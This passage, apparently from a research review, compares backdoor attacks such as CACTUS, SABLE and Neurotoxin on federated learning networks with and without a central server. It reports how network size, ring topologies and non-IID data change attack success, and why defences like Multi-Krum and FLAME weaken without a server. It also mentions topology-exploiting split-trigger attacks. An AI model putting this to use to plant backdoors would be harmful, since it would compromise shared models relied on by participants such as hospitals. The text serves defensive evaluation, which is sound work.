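Enlarging the network made tables more vulnerable than speech. With ten nodes, the average attack success rate was twice as high on speech as on tables. With 50 nodes, it fell to 6.0% on speech but rose slightly on tables, from 25.7% to 30.1%, five times the rate on speech. Feng and Stiller suggest that large models at different nodes drift further apart in a bigger network, which makes it harder for malicious updates to spread. If so, model size could matter more here than whether the data is speech or tables.

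The share of malicious nodes matters just as much. At 10%, a common share in other experiments, CACTUS hardly worked on speech under any rule, so a comparison at that share would have shown almost no difference between defences.

The ASR was low on non-IID data because the model had trouble learning anything, including the backdoor, and its clean accuracy fell by almost a third. The result therefore doesn't show that varied data protects a network. *BackDFL*, the benchmark for networks without a server, used a milder non-IID split ($\alpha=0.5$) and found a higher ASR than on IID data. Averaged over its defences and two image datasets, the ASR rose from 57% to 74% for IBA, from 33% to 52% for A3FL and from 22% to 35% for Neurotoxin.

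The two studies' results also seem to conflict on rings, in which each node has only two neighbours. CACTUS had its lowest average ASR on a ring. In *BackDFL*'s test on phone-sensor data, Neurotoxin with no defence had its highest peak ASR there, at 97.8%. A backdoor on a ring can be strong next to the attacker and weak on the far side. The results probably differ because Feng and Stiller average ASR over all honest nodes, while *BackDFL* reports the highest ASR at any honest node.

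Biswas and colleagues observed such a difference in a network of 16 nodes with one attacker and non-IID photographs. The average ASR exceeded 60%, but it exceeded 80% for the attacker's direct neighbours, so an average can obscure which participants are most exposed. Attackers may also exploit the shape of a network. *DBA-DFL* (2025) describes how they can estimate the distance between participants and use it to organise a split-trigger attack.

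### What carries over to systems with a server

Removing the server can weaken a defence. *BackDFL* tested the same defences with and without a server against Neurotoxin on the phone-sensor data, with 15% of clients malicious. With a server, Multi-Krum, FLAME and a similarity-based filter called SPP kept the ASR at about 16–21%, and the backdoor disappeared as soon as the attack stopped. Without a server, Multi-Krum and FLAME became less effective, especially in larger networks, and the ASR under SPP was close to 100%.

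The benchmark's explanation for this is that a node with ten neighbours receives models from only part of the network, so it has fewer to compare. Once the node's own model has absorbed some of the backdoor, malicious models also look more normal by comparison.

This problem should hardly affect the main CACTUS table, because every node there received all ten models. If the honest nodes apply the same rule to the same models, they all get the result a server would have calculated. In the text results, the ASRs are multiples of 1/238 for the seven rules that only compare models, as one would expect if all honest nodes shared a model, but not for FLTrust and Sentinel, which appear to rely on each node's own data.

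For those seven rules, the table is reasonable evidence about a small server-based system in which every client takes part in each round, such as a group of ten hospitals. It is weaker evidence about a service that draws a few phones at random from millions.

Non-IID data is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a central server. Multi-Krum had the best overall record against CACTUS, but only on IID data. In *BackDFL*, Neurotoxin's ASR on traffic signs under Multi-Krum was 6.0% with IID data and 77.3% with non-IID data. ASR also depended on the image dataset. With IID data, IBA's ASR under Multi-Krum was 4.6% on traffic signs and 77.5% on CIFAR-10. That gap is about as large as the one between faces and text under Krum in the CACTUS study.

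Herath and colleagues' test of SABLE provides a check on the results for faces. It used the same task, trigger and network, but with a server and non-IID data. The table compares their results for SABLE with those of Feng and Stiller.

| Aggregation rule | SABLE in the CACTUS study | SABLE in the original study |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 4.3% | 81.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 4.9% | 86.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.9% | 84.5% |
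| FLAME | 4.2% | 59.8% |

SABLE barely worked in the CACTUS study even under plain averaging, so something other than the defences must have weakened it. The labels are a likely cause. Herath and colleagues labelled every triggered face as having black hair, whatever the real hair colour. The triggers in the CACTUS study were designed to keep labels correct, and if that also applied to SABLE, its malicious nodes would have had no mislabelled examples to learn from.

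The low attack success rates for faces in the main CACTUS table may not hold against a stronger attack. FLAME held CACTUS to 3.9% on faces, but in the original study SABLE reached 59.8% against FLAME on the same task, and 80.2% with VGG-16, an older image network.
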